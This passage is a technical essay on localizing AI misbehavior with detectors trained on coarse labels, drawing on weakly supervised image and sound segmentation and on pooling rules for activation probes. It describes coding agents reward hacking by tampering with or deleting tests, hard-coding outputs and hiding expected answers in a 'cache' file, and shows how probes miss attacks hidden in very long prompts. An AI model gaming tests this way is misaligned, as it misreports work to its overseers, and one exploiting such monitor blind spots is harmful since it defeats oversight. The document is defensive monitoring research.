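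A small number of labels can improve the masks. Kolesnikov and Lampert sorted the marked regions into groups, asked a person for a few clicks per class to say which groups showed the object, and removed the marks that matched the other groups. The clicking took less than six hours for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The share of correct boxes rose from 42 to 80 percent for speedboats and from 32 to 60 percent for snowmobiles, though the average gain over the 182 affected classes was only 4.9 points. On VOC, they found serious distractors for two of the 20 classes, and removing them raised the overlap on validation images by 12.9 points for boats and 10.0 for trains.

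Removing the distractor from the map works only if its features differ enough from the object's to fall into a separate group. It can also lower the score when the original box was correct by accident. For example, a box around a whole person often overlaps a bath towel enough to count as correct for the towel, and removing the person can lose that overlap.

### Taking away the best evidence

Most remedies for masks that are too small weaken or remove the evidence the classifier relies on most, so that it has to use the rest of the object. Wei, Feng and colleagues (2017) do this most directly in *Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing*. They train a classifier, paint over the region its map marks in every training image, and train a classifier again on the painted images. If the first classifier relied on the dog's head, the second has to use the body. After several rounds, they merge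 the erased regions into one mask.

The training loss indicates how much evidence remains after each round. It settles at about 0.05 on the original images, 0.08 after one erasure and 0.1 after two, so the rest of the object is nearly as good for classification as the part the first map marked. After three erasures it settles at about 0.15, by which point many objects are mostly gone and the classifier has to rely on their surroundings.

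Wei and colleagues trained a segmentation network on the merged masks after each round and measured its overlap on the VOC validation images.

| Rounds merged | Bus | Sheep | Bird | Car | Background | Mean, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.3 | 61.4 | 45.9 | 29.2 | 82.6 | 44.9 |
| 2 | 59.3 | 69.7 | 60.9 | 44.2 | 82.2 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 64.5 | 64.1 | 54.5 | 78.5 | 50.9 |
| 4 | 57.5 | 55.9 | 59.7 | 59.0 | 74.4 | 48.8 |

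The mean peaks at three rounds, but the best number varies by class: one for buses, two for sheep, three for birds and at least four for cars. The image labels don't show where to stop. The rising training loss gives a hint, but Wei and colleagues needed true masks to see that the fourth round did harm.

In the train example, erasing the front of the locomotive leaves the rail as the best remaining evidence, ahead of the roof. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2018) warn of this problem in *Self-Erasing Network for Integral Object Attention*, and show maps of a bicycle that spread into the background as training with erasure goes on. To prevent this, they treat positions with low scores on the first map as probable background. One branch of the network reverses the sign of its features at positions below 5 percent of that map's maximum, and another learns to predict no class from positions below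 about 38 percent.

A rule that uses a guess about the background raised the final mean overlap to 57.3, from 56.1 for an erasing method without the rule. The gain is probably small because the guess comes from the same kind of classifier. If the first map gives the rail a high score, it won't count as background.

A gentler approach lowers the peaks without removing them. In *Discriminative Region Suppression for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, Kim, Han and Kim (2021) limit every feature map inside the network to a fixed share of its own maximum. With the limit at 90 percent, the map for a cat still covers mostly the head. As the limit falls, the scores for the body, and eventually the background, get closer to the head's.

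| Limit, as a share of the maximum | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean overlap | 51.9 | 56.0 | 58.7 | 62.3 | 62.8 | 62.3 | 59.6 |

Some of this gain may be a threshold effect. Kim and colleagues always mark positions above 20 percent of the map's maximum, so lowering the maximum also lowers the cutoff. In the sheep example, where the cutoff is a quarter of the maximum, a limit of 5.5 on the head's score of 10 lowers the cutoff from 2.5 to about 1.4, which brings in the body at 2. A limit of 4 lowers the cutoff to 1, which brings in the grass as well. A developer could get the same masks from the finished map by choosing a lower threshold. The limit can do more than that only because it also applies during training, when the classifier has to make up for the lost evidence.

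Suppression can also reduce classification accuracy. Kim and colleagues built a second version in which the network learns its own limits. Its mean overlap was almost the same as that of the best fixed limit (62.9 against 62.8), but its classification accuracy was higher (72.6 percent against 68.7). So two detectors can be equally good at localization even when one is clearly better at judging whole items, and a developer who sees only their classification accuracy can't tell that they localize equally well.

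*FickleNet* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2019) removes evidence at random. The network's last filter slides over the image and combines a window of 9 × 9 positions at a time. FickleNet keeps the center of each window and drops each of the other positions with a probability of up to 0.9, at which about nine of the 81 remain. It chooses again for every window, so a position dropped from one can still count in the next. After training, the same random process produces 200 different maps of each image, and FickleNet marks a pixel if its score is above the threshold in any of them.

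Mean overlap rose with the dropping rate, from 56.3 with no dropping to 59.4 at 0.5 and 61.2 at 0.9. When few positions are dropped, the most distinctive parts usually survive and are enough for classification, so the classifier relies little on the rest. But randomness alone doesn't help. Ordinary dropout, which removes a position from all windows at once, scored 49.1 at a rate of 0.9, worse than no dropping.

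These methods widen the map, which helps as long as the next best evidence also comes from the object. None of them adds information about which evidence belongs to the object.

### Five predictions for text and traces

For detectors trained on whole responses or whole runs, these findings lead to five predictions.

1. **Maps will mark the most telling tokens and miss the rest of the span.** In the run where o3 took the answer from the running scorer, the lines that search the scorer's memory are unusual in honest code, while the line that returns the result looks like any other. A map should give the search a high score and the return a low one. If Sun and colleagues are right about weak regions, the missed tokens should still score somewhat higher than similar tokens in good responses, and a lower threshold should recover some of them.

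2. **Pooling by the maximum, or something close to it, will give narrower maps than pooling by the mean.** Under the maximum, one token with a score of 5 gives the whole response a score of 5, and only that token's score affects the loss. Under the mean, a single token in a response of 1,000 would need a score of 5,000 to do the same if the others scored zero. Raising the scores of many tokens is easier, so the map should spread.

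3. **Maps will also mark whatever reliably accompanies the misbehavior.** If agents that cheat usually open the test files first, and honest agents in the training data rarely do, the map should mark the opening of the files. It may even score that step above parts of the cheat, and then no threshold will separate them. Adding honest runs in which the agent opens the test files should lower the score of that step. If it doesn't, the explanation from co-occurrence is probably wrong for traces.

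4. **Refinement will widen maps, and it can overshoot or entrench errors.** Hiding the top-scoring tokens and retraining should first uncover more of the bad span and then move on to harmless text around it. The best number of rounds should differ between kinds of misbehavior, as it does between buses and cars. If the first map marks the wrong step, spreading its scores or training on them should make that error more firmly established.

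5. **Without some fine labels, developers won't be able to choose thresholds or methods soundly.** The best limit for suppression and the best number of erasures both came from comparisons with true masks. Accuracy on whole responses can't replace those comparisons, since it may rise while the map stays the same or gets worse. A small set of labeled spans or steps may be enough, but the developer has to keep the examples used for these choices separate from the ones used for the final test.

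## Choosing what the coarse label should mean

For most photos, people can easily agree whether the label "contains a dog" applies. "The agent cheated" is harder to apply, because an agent may try to cheat and fail, or cheat in one step of an otherwise honest run. A developer must decide which of these runs to label positive, and this affects where the detector locates misbehavior as well as whether it flags the run. If runs labeled negative contain misbehavior, the detector learns not to flag it.

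### Attempts and successes

An agent that deletes a failing test may still fail if another test catches the bug. Jiang and colleagues labeled the attempt separately from its result in 173,561 coding runs. The agent, Qwen3-8B, received a programming problem and a file of visible tests, which it could edit in some runs and only read in others. Twelve hidden tests checked whether the program worked.

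Let $A = 1$ if the final files show a shortcut: tampering with the tests, hard-coding the expected outputs, adding special cases for the visible inputs, or bypassing the evaluation. Let $G = 1$ if the program passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. The two labels are

$$y_{\text{attempt}} = A, \qquad y_{\text{success}} = A \cdot G.$$

Jiang and colleagues trained the same detectors on each label. These are the AUROCs on problems with editable tests, comparing only runs on the same problem:

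| Detector | Trained on attempts, tested on attempts | Trained on successes, tested on attempts | Trained on successes, tested on successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on pooled activations | 0.962 | 0.303 | 0.987 |
| Mean of the eight highest token scores | 0.981 | 0.650 | 0.968 |
| Probe after a question about honesty | 0.990 | 0.149 | 0.882 |
| Probes on a rereading of the final files | 0.998 | 0.133 | 0.927 |

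An AUROC of 0.133 is far worse than chance. The detector scores a run without an attempt higher than a run with one about 87 percent of the time.

This happens because the success label counts failed attempts as negatives. The training runs with editable tests include 11,003 attempts, of which only 294 succeeded. The other 97 percent teach the detector that tampering is a sign of a good run. The lines that delete a test could therefore get some of the lowest scores on a map.

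Another possible explanation is that the detectors were trained on too few successful cases of tampering, since nearly all the successes in the training data came from runs with read-only tests. To check this, Jiang and colleagues trained only on runs with editable tests and cut the attempts to 294 as well. The activation probes still scored 0.94 at ranking attempts when trained on attempts and 0.44 when trained on successes. The honesty-question probe scored 0.99 and 0.18.

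Removing the failed attempts from the negatives raised the two low figures only to 0.51 and 0.65, so the wrong negatives don't fully explain them. Probes trained only to predict whether a run passes the visible tests also ranked attempts below other runs. Since every successful cheat passes and most attempts don't, the success label probably also trains detectors to look for code that will pass.

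When the tests were read-only, the gap was small. Among runs that failed the visible tests, training on attempts raised the AUROC by 0.004 to 0.15, and the best detectors reached about 0.99 with either label. This may be because 79 percent of the read-only attempts in the training data succeeded, which left far fewer attempts as negatives.

The attempt label is worse for finding successes. Detectors trained on it ranked successes at only 0.72 to 0.82 because they also ranked failed attempts highly. A developer who wants to know which scores are inflated therefore also needs the success label, and has to separate cheating from honest failure.

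Kezendirane (2026) does this in *Hacking or Just Failing?* by repairing the final state. The agent has to match orders with delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders in its list that it has marked complete. In three scripted runs, the score is 1.0 although only half of the orders are right. The agent makes honest mistakes in the first run, marks unfinished orders complete in the second, and removes unfinished orders from the list in the third. Kezendirane clears the false marks or restores the missing orders, then recalculates the score. It stays at 1.0 for the run with honest mistakes and falls to 0.5 for the other two.

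Kezendirane's attempt label comes from rules that check the state before each action, which also identify the step where the attempt occurred. When a developer can write such a rule, the fine label requires no extra annotation.

### Comparing runs of the same task

Some problems are much easier to cheat on than others. In the editable-test part of the test set, three problems account for 80 percent of the 333 successful cheats. A detector that recognized only those three problems would have an AUROC close to 0.9 over all runs.

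Jiang and colleagues avoid this by comparing runs within each problem. For each problem $p$ that has both positive and negative runs, they calculate how often a positive run gets the higher score, and then average over these problems:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \Pr\left(s_p^+ > s_p^-\right),$$

where $P$ is the set of such problems, $s_p^+$ and $s_p^-$ are the scores of a random positive and a random negative run on problem $p$, and ties count half. Adding a constant to every score on one problem changes nothing, so recognizing the problem can't help. The detector that knows only the three problems would score 0.5.

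The two measures can differ a lot. When trained on the success label, CodeBERT, a small text classifier, scored 0.929 at ranking successes over all runs but 0.737 within problems. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe that predicts whether an answer is correct beat a word-frequency baseline by 0.131 overall. Its lead was 0.044 among answers to the same question, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

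This is the problem of rails and trains again, and one remedy is to add images of empty track. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2022) report in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation using Out-of-Distribution Data* that this requires only a few more image-level labels. Kamalzare, Kahani and colleagues (2019) had already proposed a system that recommends which scenes to add, in *The effect of scene context on weakly supervised semantic segmentation*. For agents, the added runs should be honest runs on the same task under the same instructions.

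In the data that Belenky and colleagues used, all 2,386 hacking runs came from agents told to hack, but so did 2,376 of the honest runs, in which the agent refused to. Belenky and colleagues left out a version of the hacking runs in which the instruction was still visible, since a detector could have matched on the instruction alone.

Comparing runs of the same task doesn't remove cues that vary between those runs. On problems with editable tests, ranking runs by how short their final turn was gives an AUROC of 0.784 for attempts. On problems with read-only tests, ranking them by whether they passed gives 0.742. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the read-only comparison using only runs that passed, and the probes still reached an AUROC of at least 0.993.

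A high within-problem AUROC also doesn't show that the map is right. If a detector gives high scores to words from the problem description in every run, good or bad, the ranking of runs within that problem may not change, but a reviewer would still see those words marked. Honest runs on the same task can fix this only if the developer trains on enough of them, rather than using them just for evaluation.

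### Cutoffs hidden in labels

Many labels for long texts depend on a cutoff. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) used long answers from two Llama models. A language model with web search had checked the entities in these answers. They counted an answer as hallucinated if at least 10 percent of its checked entities were unsupported. The median answer had 13 checked entities for the smaller model and 14 for the larger one. An answer with one unsupported entity out of 13 (7.7 percent) therefore counts as "not hallucinated".

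The bag's label is then no longer the maximum of the instance labels. If $y_i = 1$ when entity $i$ is unsupported, the label is positive when

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \ge 0.1.$$

Under the standard multiple-instance assumption, a negative label on an answer with 13 entities means that all 13 are correct. With the cutoff, a negative answer could have no errors or one error in any of the 13 places, so there are 14 possibilities. A negative answer with 25 entities could have up to two errors, which gives 326 possibilities. This is like labeling a photo "no dog" whenever dogs cover less than a tenth of it.

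Some negative bags therefore contain positive instances, as the solved escape-room puzzles did. If a detector correctly gives its highest score to the one unsupported entity in a negative answer, training with a rule like the maximum pushes that score down. The label also depends on how many entities the answer contains, so an answer with one unsupported entity is positive if it has 10 entities in total and negative if it has 11.

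The cutoff is reasonable for judging whole answers. Even with this cutoff, 67 percent of the smaller model's test answers were positive, and a stricter rule would have left fewer negatives. Fujikawa and Sato evaluate their detectors, which the next section covers, only on whole answers. For localization, a developer could train with answers that have no unsupported entities as negatives and answers above the cutoff as positives, leaving out those in between. This would shrink the training set, and the remaining negatives could still contain errors that the entity check doesn't cover.

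Labels for short answers can also depend on hidden cutoffs. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), one labeling rule counts an answer to an answerable question as grounded if it contains the reference answer, or if its embedding has a similarity of at least 0.72 to the reference. An answer that adds an invented detail to the reference therefore still counts as grounded. The rule's labels differed from a language-model judge's on borderline cases such as partly grounded answers, and Salehmohamed and colleagues trained on the judge's labels.

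*From Signals to Transfer* (2026) also recommends labeling with judges rather than word overlap, partly because probes reached their highest AUROC on judges' labels. The higher AUROC is weak evidence that these labels are more accurate, because a probe can also predict a judge's consistent mistakes.

### Three meanings of "where"

Even with a clean label, "where did the agent cheat?" can have several right answers. Here is an invented run, with the chance at each step that the run will end in cheating:

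| Step | What the agent does | Chance of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Tries an honest solution, which is too slow | 0.10 |
| 4 | Decides that a proper solution isn't worth the effort | 0.80 |
| 7 | Saves the expected outputs in a file called "cache" | 0.95 |
| 10 | Submits a program that prints the contents of that file | 1.00 |

Cheating became likely at step 4. The agent introduced the cheat at step 7, but a reader may not see it until step 10, since cache files are common in honest code. A reviewer who needs proof wants to find step 10, and someone repairing the run wants to find step 7. A developer trying to prevent similar runs may care most about step 4. The coarse label marks the whole run as positive, so it can't be used to choose among these steps.

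A detector that reads activations may mark the point where cheating became likely, even if its developer wanted one of the other two. On problems with editable tests, the best activation-only detector from Jiang and colleagues scored 0.887 at ranking attempts after only a tenth of the final turn. They did not record when each shortcut began, so the detector may have been predicting a shortcut or responding to something the agent had already done.

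Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, measured a similar turning point in mathematical reasoning, the step after which the model can no longer recover. They cut a wrong solution off at many points and had the model continue several times from each. If $V_t$ is the share of continuations from step $t$ that reach the right answer, recovery is lost at the first step where

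$$\max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'} \le 0.1.$$

Merrill and Srivastava use resampling in a similar way to find when a model commits to deception. When a sign error ruins the solution, the step that introduces it is also the point of no return, but if the model would usually notice and correct the error, that point comes later or never.

The label "wrong answer" also covers solutions that never had such a step. For the larger of two models, a probe trained on this label was worse at flagging the wrong solutions that did have one. It missed 81 percent of those in which the model at some point lost the ability to recover, compared with 47 percent of those in which it could still have recovered at the end.

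Locating the turning point was harder still. For the smaller model, Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on the turning points themselves. It did not beat a content-blind baseline, which guesses a location from position alone, in any of 10 runs. The average of five such probes beat the baseline in one of two settings. The training labels were noisy because each estimate came from 4 to 16 continuations, so better labels might change the result.

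### Writing and auditing a label

1. Define the behavior and the standard it breaks. The prompts in Jiang and colleagues' study allowed shortcuts, so they defined a shortcut by the designer's goal, a general solution that passes the hidden tests. The definition should also list the kinds of misbehavior it covers. A detector trained without examples of test tampering ranked it at 0.76, compared with 0.97 for one trained with them.

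2. Record the attempt, its success and any instruction to misbehave in separate fields. Keep counts of errors too, since a developer can apply a cutoff later but can't recover the counts from a yes or no.

3. Note what evidence the labeler sees. Jiang and colleagues' labels describe only the final files. If an agent writes a shortcut and then removes it, the run can get a negative label, and a map that correctly marks the shortcut will look wrong.

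4. Choose the meaning of "where" before anyone marks a step, and give annotators an example in which the three meanings differ.

5. For each task with bad runs, collect honest runs under the same instructions. Include honest failures as well as successes.

6. Test the labeler on runs with a known answer. Kezendirane scripted 30 runs in which the agent raised its score by adding orders that weren't part of the task. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite usually described this correctly but never flagged it, even when the prompt defined manipulation by its effect on the score.

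7. Read a random sample of the negatives. Jiang and colleagues at first skipped runs with almost no solution code, among others, and treated them as negatives. In a sample of 1,000 unjudged runs with editable tests they found 104 shortcuts, nearly all of them emptied test files. Two detectors trained on the first labels ranked such runs below honest failures, at 0.16 and 0.20. Judging the skipped groups in full added 8,413 positives, and among the sampled runs that remained unjudged, only 5 of 901 were shortcuts.

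## Choosing how token scores combine into one score

A detector that scores tokens needs a pooling rule to combine those scores, because the coarse label applies only to the whole response. The rule also affects the map of token scores, because training compares the pooled score with the label and then adjusts the token scores that went into it. If the rule ignores most tokens, the detector learns little about them.

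The second prediction was that pooling by the maximum would give narrower maps than pooling by the mean. This held when researchers tested it on sound recordings. Researchers have also compared pooling rules on text many times, but mostly by how well the detector judges whole responses.

### Six rules

Let $s_i$ be the score of token $i$ in a response of $n$ tokens.

| Rule | Response score | Tokens that training adjusts |
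|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i$ | all, equally |
| Maximum | $\max_i s_i$ | the highest one |
| Top-$k$ mean | average of the $k$ highest scores | those $k$, equally |
| Softmax-weighted | $\sum_i w_i s_i$, with $w_i = e^{s_i/\phi} / \sum_j e^{s_j/\phi}$ | all, but mostly the highest |
| Attention | $\sum_i a_i s_i$, with $a_i = e^{q_i} / \sum_j e^{q_j}$ | all, in proportion to $a_i$ |
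| Rolling window | highest average over $T$ consecutive tokens | those in the best window, equally |

The temperature $\phi$ controls how strongly softmax weighting favors high scores. A low temperature brings the combined score close to the maximum token score, and a high one brings it close to the mean. In attention pooling, the detector learns a second score $q_i$ for each token, which determines how much that token counts.

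The last column covers only the direct effect. All tokens share one detector, so raising the score of one token also raises the scores of similar tokens in other responses.

### A response of 100 tokens

Suppose a bad response has 100 tokens, of which 90 score −1, nine score 1 and one scores 6. The last three columns below give the gradient for one token of each kind, which is how fast the response score rises as that token's score rises. In each row, the gradients of all 100 tokens add up to 1. The softmax temperature is 1.

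| Rule | Response score | Token at 6 | Each token at 1 | Each token at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.75 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Top-10 mean | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Softmax-weighted | 5.2 | 1.55 | −0.019 | −0.004 |
| Maximum | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the token scores are averaged, 90 percent of the gradient goes to the 90 low-scoring tokens. If those tokens are harmless, training on this response mostly raises the wrong scores. Training on good responses partly offsets this, because it lowers the scores of many of the same harmless words.

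Softmax weighting gives some tokens negative gradients because its weights depend on the scores. At a temperature of 1, the gradient for token $i$ is $w_i(1 + s_i - S)$, where $S$ is the response score. It is negative for any token more than 1 point below $S$, because raising that token's score shifts weight toward a low score. On a bad response, training therefore raises the score of the token at 6 and slightly lowers the scores of the other 99, including the nine that score 1. If those nine belong to the bad span, the map becomes too narrow.

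The score from a rolling window depends on the order of the tokens. With a window of ten, the response scores 1.5 if the ten highest-scoring tokens are adjacent. If they are far apart, the best window holds the token scoring 6 and nine tokens scoring −1, so the response scores −0.3. Training then raises the scores of those nine neighbors as much as the score of the top token. With attention pooling, the response could score anywhere between −1 and 6, depending on the learned weights.

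All of these rules start from the same map of token scores. A threshold of 0 marks ten tokens, and a threshold of 3 marks only the token that scores 6. If all ten are bad, the threshold of 3 has a recall of 0.1. If only the token that scores 6 is bad, the threshold of 0 has a precision of 0.1.

The classification of the whole response can also contradict the map. With a threshold of 0 for both, mean pooling classifies this response as good even though ten of its tokens are marked bad in the map. Only the maximum guarantees that a response is classified as bad exactly when at least one of its tokens is.

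### When softmax weighting turns into averaging

The same softmax rule gives a very different result if the token scores are first converted to probabilities. The sigmoid function turns −1, 1 and 6 into 0.27, 0.73 and 0.998. The softmax-weighted score is then 0.35, close to the mean of 0.32 and far from the maximum.

McFee, Salamon and Bello (2018), in *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection*, explain why. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the largest value of $e^{s}$ is only 2.7 times the smallest, so no token in a 100-token response can get more than 2.7 percent of the weight. This limit shrinks as the response gets longer. With unbounded scores, the token that scored 6 got 88 percent.

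Temperature has a similar effect. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used softmax weighting with a temperature of 5, which gives the example response a score of −0.49. A temperature of 1 gives it 5.2. Training can therefore adjust the scores of very different tokens in two detectors that both use "softmax pooling".

McFee and colleagues let the detector learn how sharp the weighting should be. Their rule, auto-pool, multiplies each probability by a learned number $\alpha$ before computing the weights. It equals the mean at $\alpha = 0$ and approaches the maximum as $\alpha$ grows. With $\alpha = 5$, one token among 100 can get up to 60 percent of the weight. Auto-pool also avoids a problem with the maximum early in training. The scores are nearly random then, so the maximum trains the detector on whichever instance happens to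 score highest. Still, the detector learns $\alpha$ from coarse labels, so training tunes $\alpha$ for correct verdicts, not correct maps.

### The argument from segmentation

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues gave the original argument about pooling when they introduced class activation maps. If the class score is the mean, every low score inside an object reduces it, so the network benefits from finding all of the object's parts. If the class score is the maximum, only the highest score counts. The researchers therefore expected averaging to favor the object's full extent and the maximum to favor its most distinctive part. In their tests, the two rules classified images about equally well, but averaging localized objects better.

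The argument works best for large objects, because high scores outside the object also raise the mean. McFee and colleagues note that averaging assumes an event takes up most of the recording. A cheat may take up only three lines of a long trace, so averaging suits it less well than a dog that fills half a photo.

### What happened with sound

Sound recordings are a useful test because they have an order in time, like responses, and the events in them are often short. In *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, Wang, Li and Metze (2018) trained the same type of network with each of five pooling rules. They used 50,030 ten-second YouTube clips, labeled only with which of 17 vehicle and warning sounds they contained. They then tested the networks on 488 separate clips labeled with start and end times, checking which sounds each network marked in each one-second segment.

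One of the rules, linear softmax, weights each frame by its own probability, so the clip's score is $\sum_i p_i^2 / \sum_i p_i$. For a clip that contains the sound, training raises the frame probabilities that are more than half the clip's score and lowers the rest. Three frames at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give a score of 0.71, so training raises the first two and lowers the third. The other softmax rule in the comparison weights each frame by $e^{p_i}$, which McFee and colleagues showed to be close to averaging.

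The test clips contain 4,360 correct marks, counting each sound in each segment separately. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Rule | Marks made | Precision | Recall | F1, segments | F1, whole clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 2,459 | 49.0 | 27.7 | 35.4 | 45.3 |
| Linear softmax | 4,019 | 45.6 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 49.5 |
| Attention | 5,235 | 36.8 | 44.2 | 40.1 | 49.2 |
| Exponential softmax | 5,558 | 38.2 | 48.6 | 42.8 | 48.5 |
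| Mean | 5,872 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 41.3 | 50.0 |

As predicted, the maximum gave the narrowest maps and the mean gave the widest. The maximum missed 72 percent of the correct marks. The mean found many more of them, but almost two thirds of its marks were wrong. The mean was the best rule for judging whole clips, though two other rules localized better.

Part of the difference in width may come from the thresholds, which Wang and colleagues chose to maximize F1 on whole clips and then applied to segments. A clip's mean is lower than its peaks, so a threshold chosen for the mean will tend to be low for individual segments. A fairer comparison would use some fine labels to choose a separate segment threshold for each rule.

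The best rule also changed with the training data and the measure. When Wang and colleagues trained a larger network on two million clips with 527 kinds of sound, the mean had the highest segment F1 (46.8) and the maximum again had the lowest (42.2). Linear softmax had the lowest error rate in both experiments. The error rate is the number of missed, extra and wrongly named sounds as a percentage of the number of correct marks, so extra marks can push it above 100 percent. In the larger experiment, it was 78.9 percent for linear softmax and 101.8 percent for the mean.

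The problem with attention pooling was that a clip's score could be right while some of its frame scores were wrong. When a clip doesn't contain the target sound, training can lower the clip's score either by lowering the high frame scores or by moving the attention weight to frames that already score low. The second way leaves the high frame scores in place. For example, the attention network correctly classified a clip with a bicycle and no bus as having no bus, but several seconds of the clip scored above the threshold for a bus.

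Something similar can happen in text. McKenzie and colleagues show a prompt in which a probe gives the word "jammer" a high score for being high-stakes, but puts most of its attention on "research" and "purposes" and classifies the prompt as low-stakes. A map of the token scores would mark "jammer" and a map of the attention weights would mark the other two words, so anyone who publishes such a map should say whether it shows scores or weights.

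A rule can also follow from probability theory and still be useless for localization. Noisy-or pooling treats the instances as independent and computes the chance that at least one is positive, $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$. In *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (2018), the same three researchers found that the maximum could localize speech sounds and sound events, while noisy-or failed. One reason may be that noisy-or can give the response a high score even when every token's score is low. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.05, the response gets 0.994.

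### Rules for short and long answers

Niu and colleagues' hallucination detector, HaMI, uses a top-$k$ mean in which $k$ grows with the length of the answer. It averages 2 tokens from a 10-token answer and 11 from a 100-token answer. For each pair of a wrong and a right answer, the main loss is

$$1 - \bar{s}^{\,+} + \bar{s}^{\,-},$$

where $\bar{s}^{\,+}$ and $\bar{s}^{\,-}$ are the top-$k$ means (as magnitudes) of the wrong and the right answer. If only one token in a 100-token answer is wrong, training also raises the ten others with the highest scores. On right answers it lowers the highest scores, which are the ones most likely to cause false alarms.

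A second term penalizes $(s_i - s_{i-1})^2$ for each pair of neighboring tokens, so that scores change gradually along the answer. Suppose one token scores 1 and the tokens around it score 0. The penalty is 2, with 1 from the rise and 1 from the fall. Raising the neighbor on each side to 0.5 reduces it to 1. The term should widen each peak, which helps if the neighbors are also wrong but hurts if they aren't. Niu and colleagues say that the selected tokens may lie near the exact answer rather than on it, and that the smoothness term can capture this. Their main ablations don't test the term separately.

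Unlike HaMI, which pools token scores, Fujikawa and Sato's detector pools token features. It turns each token's activations into 256 features, takes the maximum of each feature over all tokens, and computes the response score as a weighted sum of the 256 maxima. Fujikawa and Sato compared it with an otherwise identical detector that averages each feature, using three language models and four question-answering datasets. Taking the maximum gave a higher AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with an average lead of between 1.5 and 2.1 points, depending on the language model.

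They attribute this to sparse evidence. If a feature responds to only a few tokens, averaging dilutes it with zeros, which also shrinks the gradient. When every feature is active on a tenth of the tokens, the gradient is at least ten times as large under the maximum as under the mean, provided that the token supplying each maximum has activations at least as large as those of the other active tokens. This comparison uses the same weights for both rules, so the trained detectors may not differ by as much.

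The maximum also works well only when taken over good features. When Fujikawa and Sato pooled the raw activations and computed features afterward, the maximum did worse than the mean in nine of the 12 combinations.

These answers averaged 6 to 35 tokens. On long answers, with a median length of about 740 tokens, the maximum led by 2.4 points for the smaller of two models and tied with the mean for the larger.

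| AUROC, whole long answers | Smaller Llama model | Larger Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| Best single-token probe | 0.647 | 0.637 |
| HaMI | 0.711 | 0.665 |
| Feature-wise mean | 0.759 | 0.739 |
| Feature-wise maximum | 0.783 | 0.739 |

The sparse-evidence argument suggests a larger lead on long answers, since one wrong claim makes up less of a long answer. The smaller model's result fits this, but the tie doesn't. The label may help explain the tie, because its cutoff of 10 percent unsupported entities makes the detector estimate a proportion, which suits a mean.

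All of these results are for whole answers. Fujikawa and Sato leave the localization of errors at the token level to future work.

### Why feature-wise pooling gives no token scores

With a feature-wise maximum, different tokens can supply different features, so the response score isn't a combination of separate token scores. Here is a small case with three tokens and two features, where the first feature has weight 2 and the second has weight −1:

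| Token | Features | Score on its own | Change in the response score from including it | Credit for the features it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0 | 6 | +2 | 6 |
| B | 2, 4 | 0 | −3 | −4 |
| C | 0, 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The largest value of the first feature is 3, from A, and the largest value of the second is 4, from B, so the response score is $2 \times 3 - 4 = 2$. The last three columns are all reasonable ways to score a token, but they disagree. The first ignores the other tokens. The second depends heavily on duplicates. If the response contained another copy of A, removing either copy would not change the response score, so neither would get any credit. The third adds up to the response score, but it gives A all 6 points for the first feature even though B would have supplied 4 of them without A.

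Averaging doesn't have this problem if the rest of the calculation is linear. As with class activation maps, the response score is then the average of separate token scores. In the example, the token scores are 6, 0 and −1, so the response score is 5/3. Fujikawa and Sato's mean detector therefore provides a map of token scores, which their better detector doesn't provide.

The order of scoring and averaging also matters for attention probes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores every token before averaging, which makes heatmaps possible, but its attention probe classifies a weighted average of the activations. If that classifier is linear, a developer can still split its output into one part per token. If it is nonlinear, classifying the average is different from averaging the classifications, as McFee and colleagues point out, so a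 classifier that works well for the whole input may not give a usable score for each instance.

### A short attack in a very long prompt

Length affects the rules differently. Adding 10,000 harmless tokens that score −1 to the 100-token example changes the response scores as follows:

| Rule | 100 tokens | 10,100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.75 | −1.00 |
| Mean of the top tenth | 1.5 | −0.98 |
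| Softmax-weighted | 5.2 | −0.3 |
| Top-10 mean | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 |

Kramár, Engels and colleagues encountered this problem at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and trained most of these probes without long prompts. They then hid attack requests among code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. A deployed probe must also avoid flagging harmless prompts of the same length.

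| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Maximum for each attention head | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The rolling-window probe computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Harmless text outside that window can't dilute the score, and one unusual token has less influence than under a plain maximum. The "maximum for each head" probe has several attention heads, each with its own token scores, and adds up the highest score from each head. Like Fujikawa and Sato's detector, it can combine evidence from several tokens, so it has no single map either.

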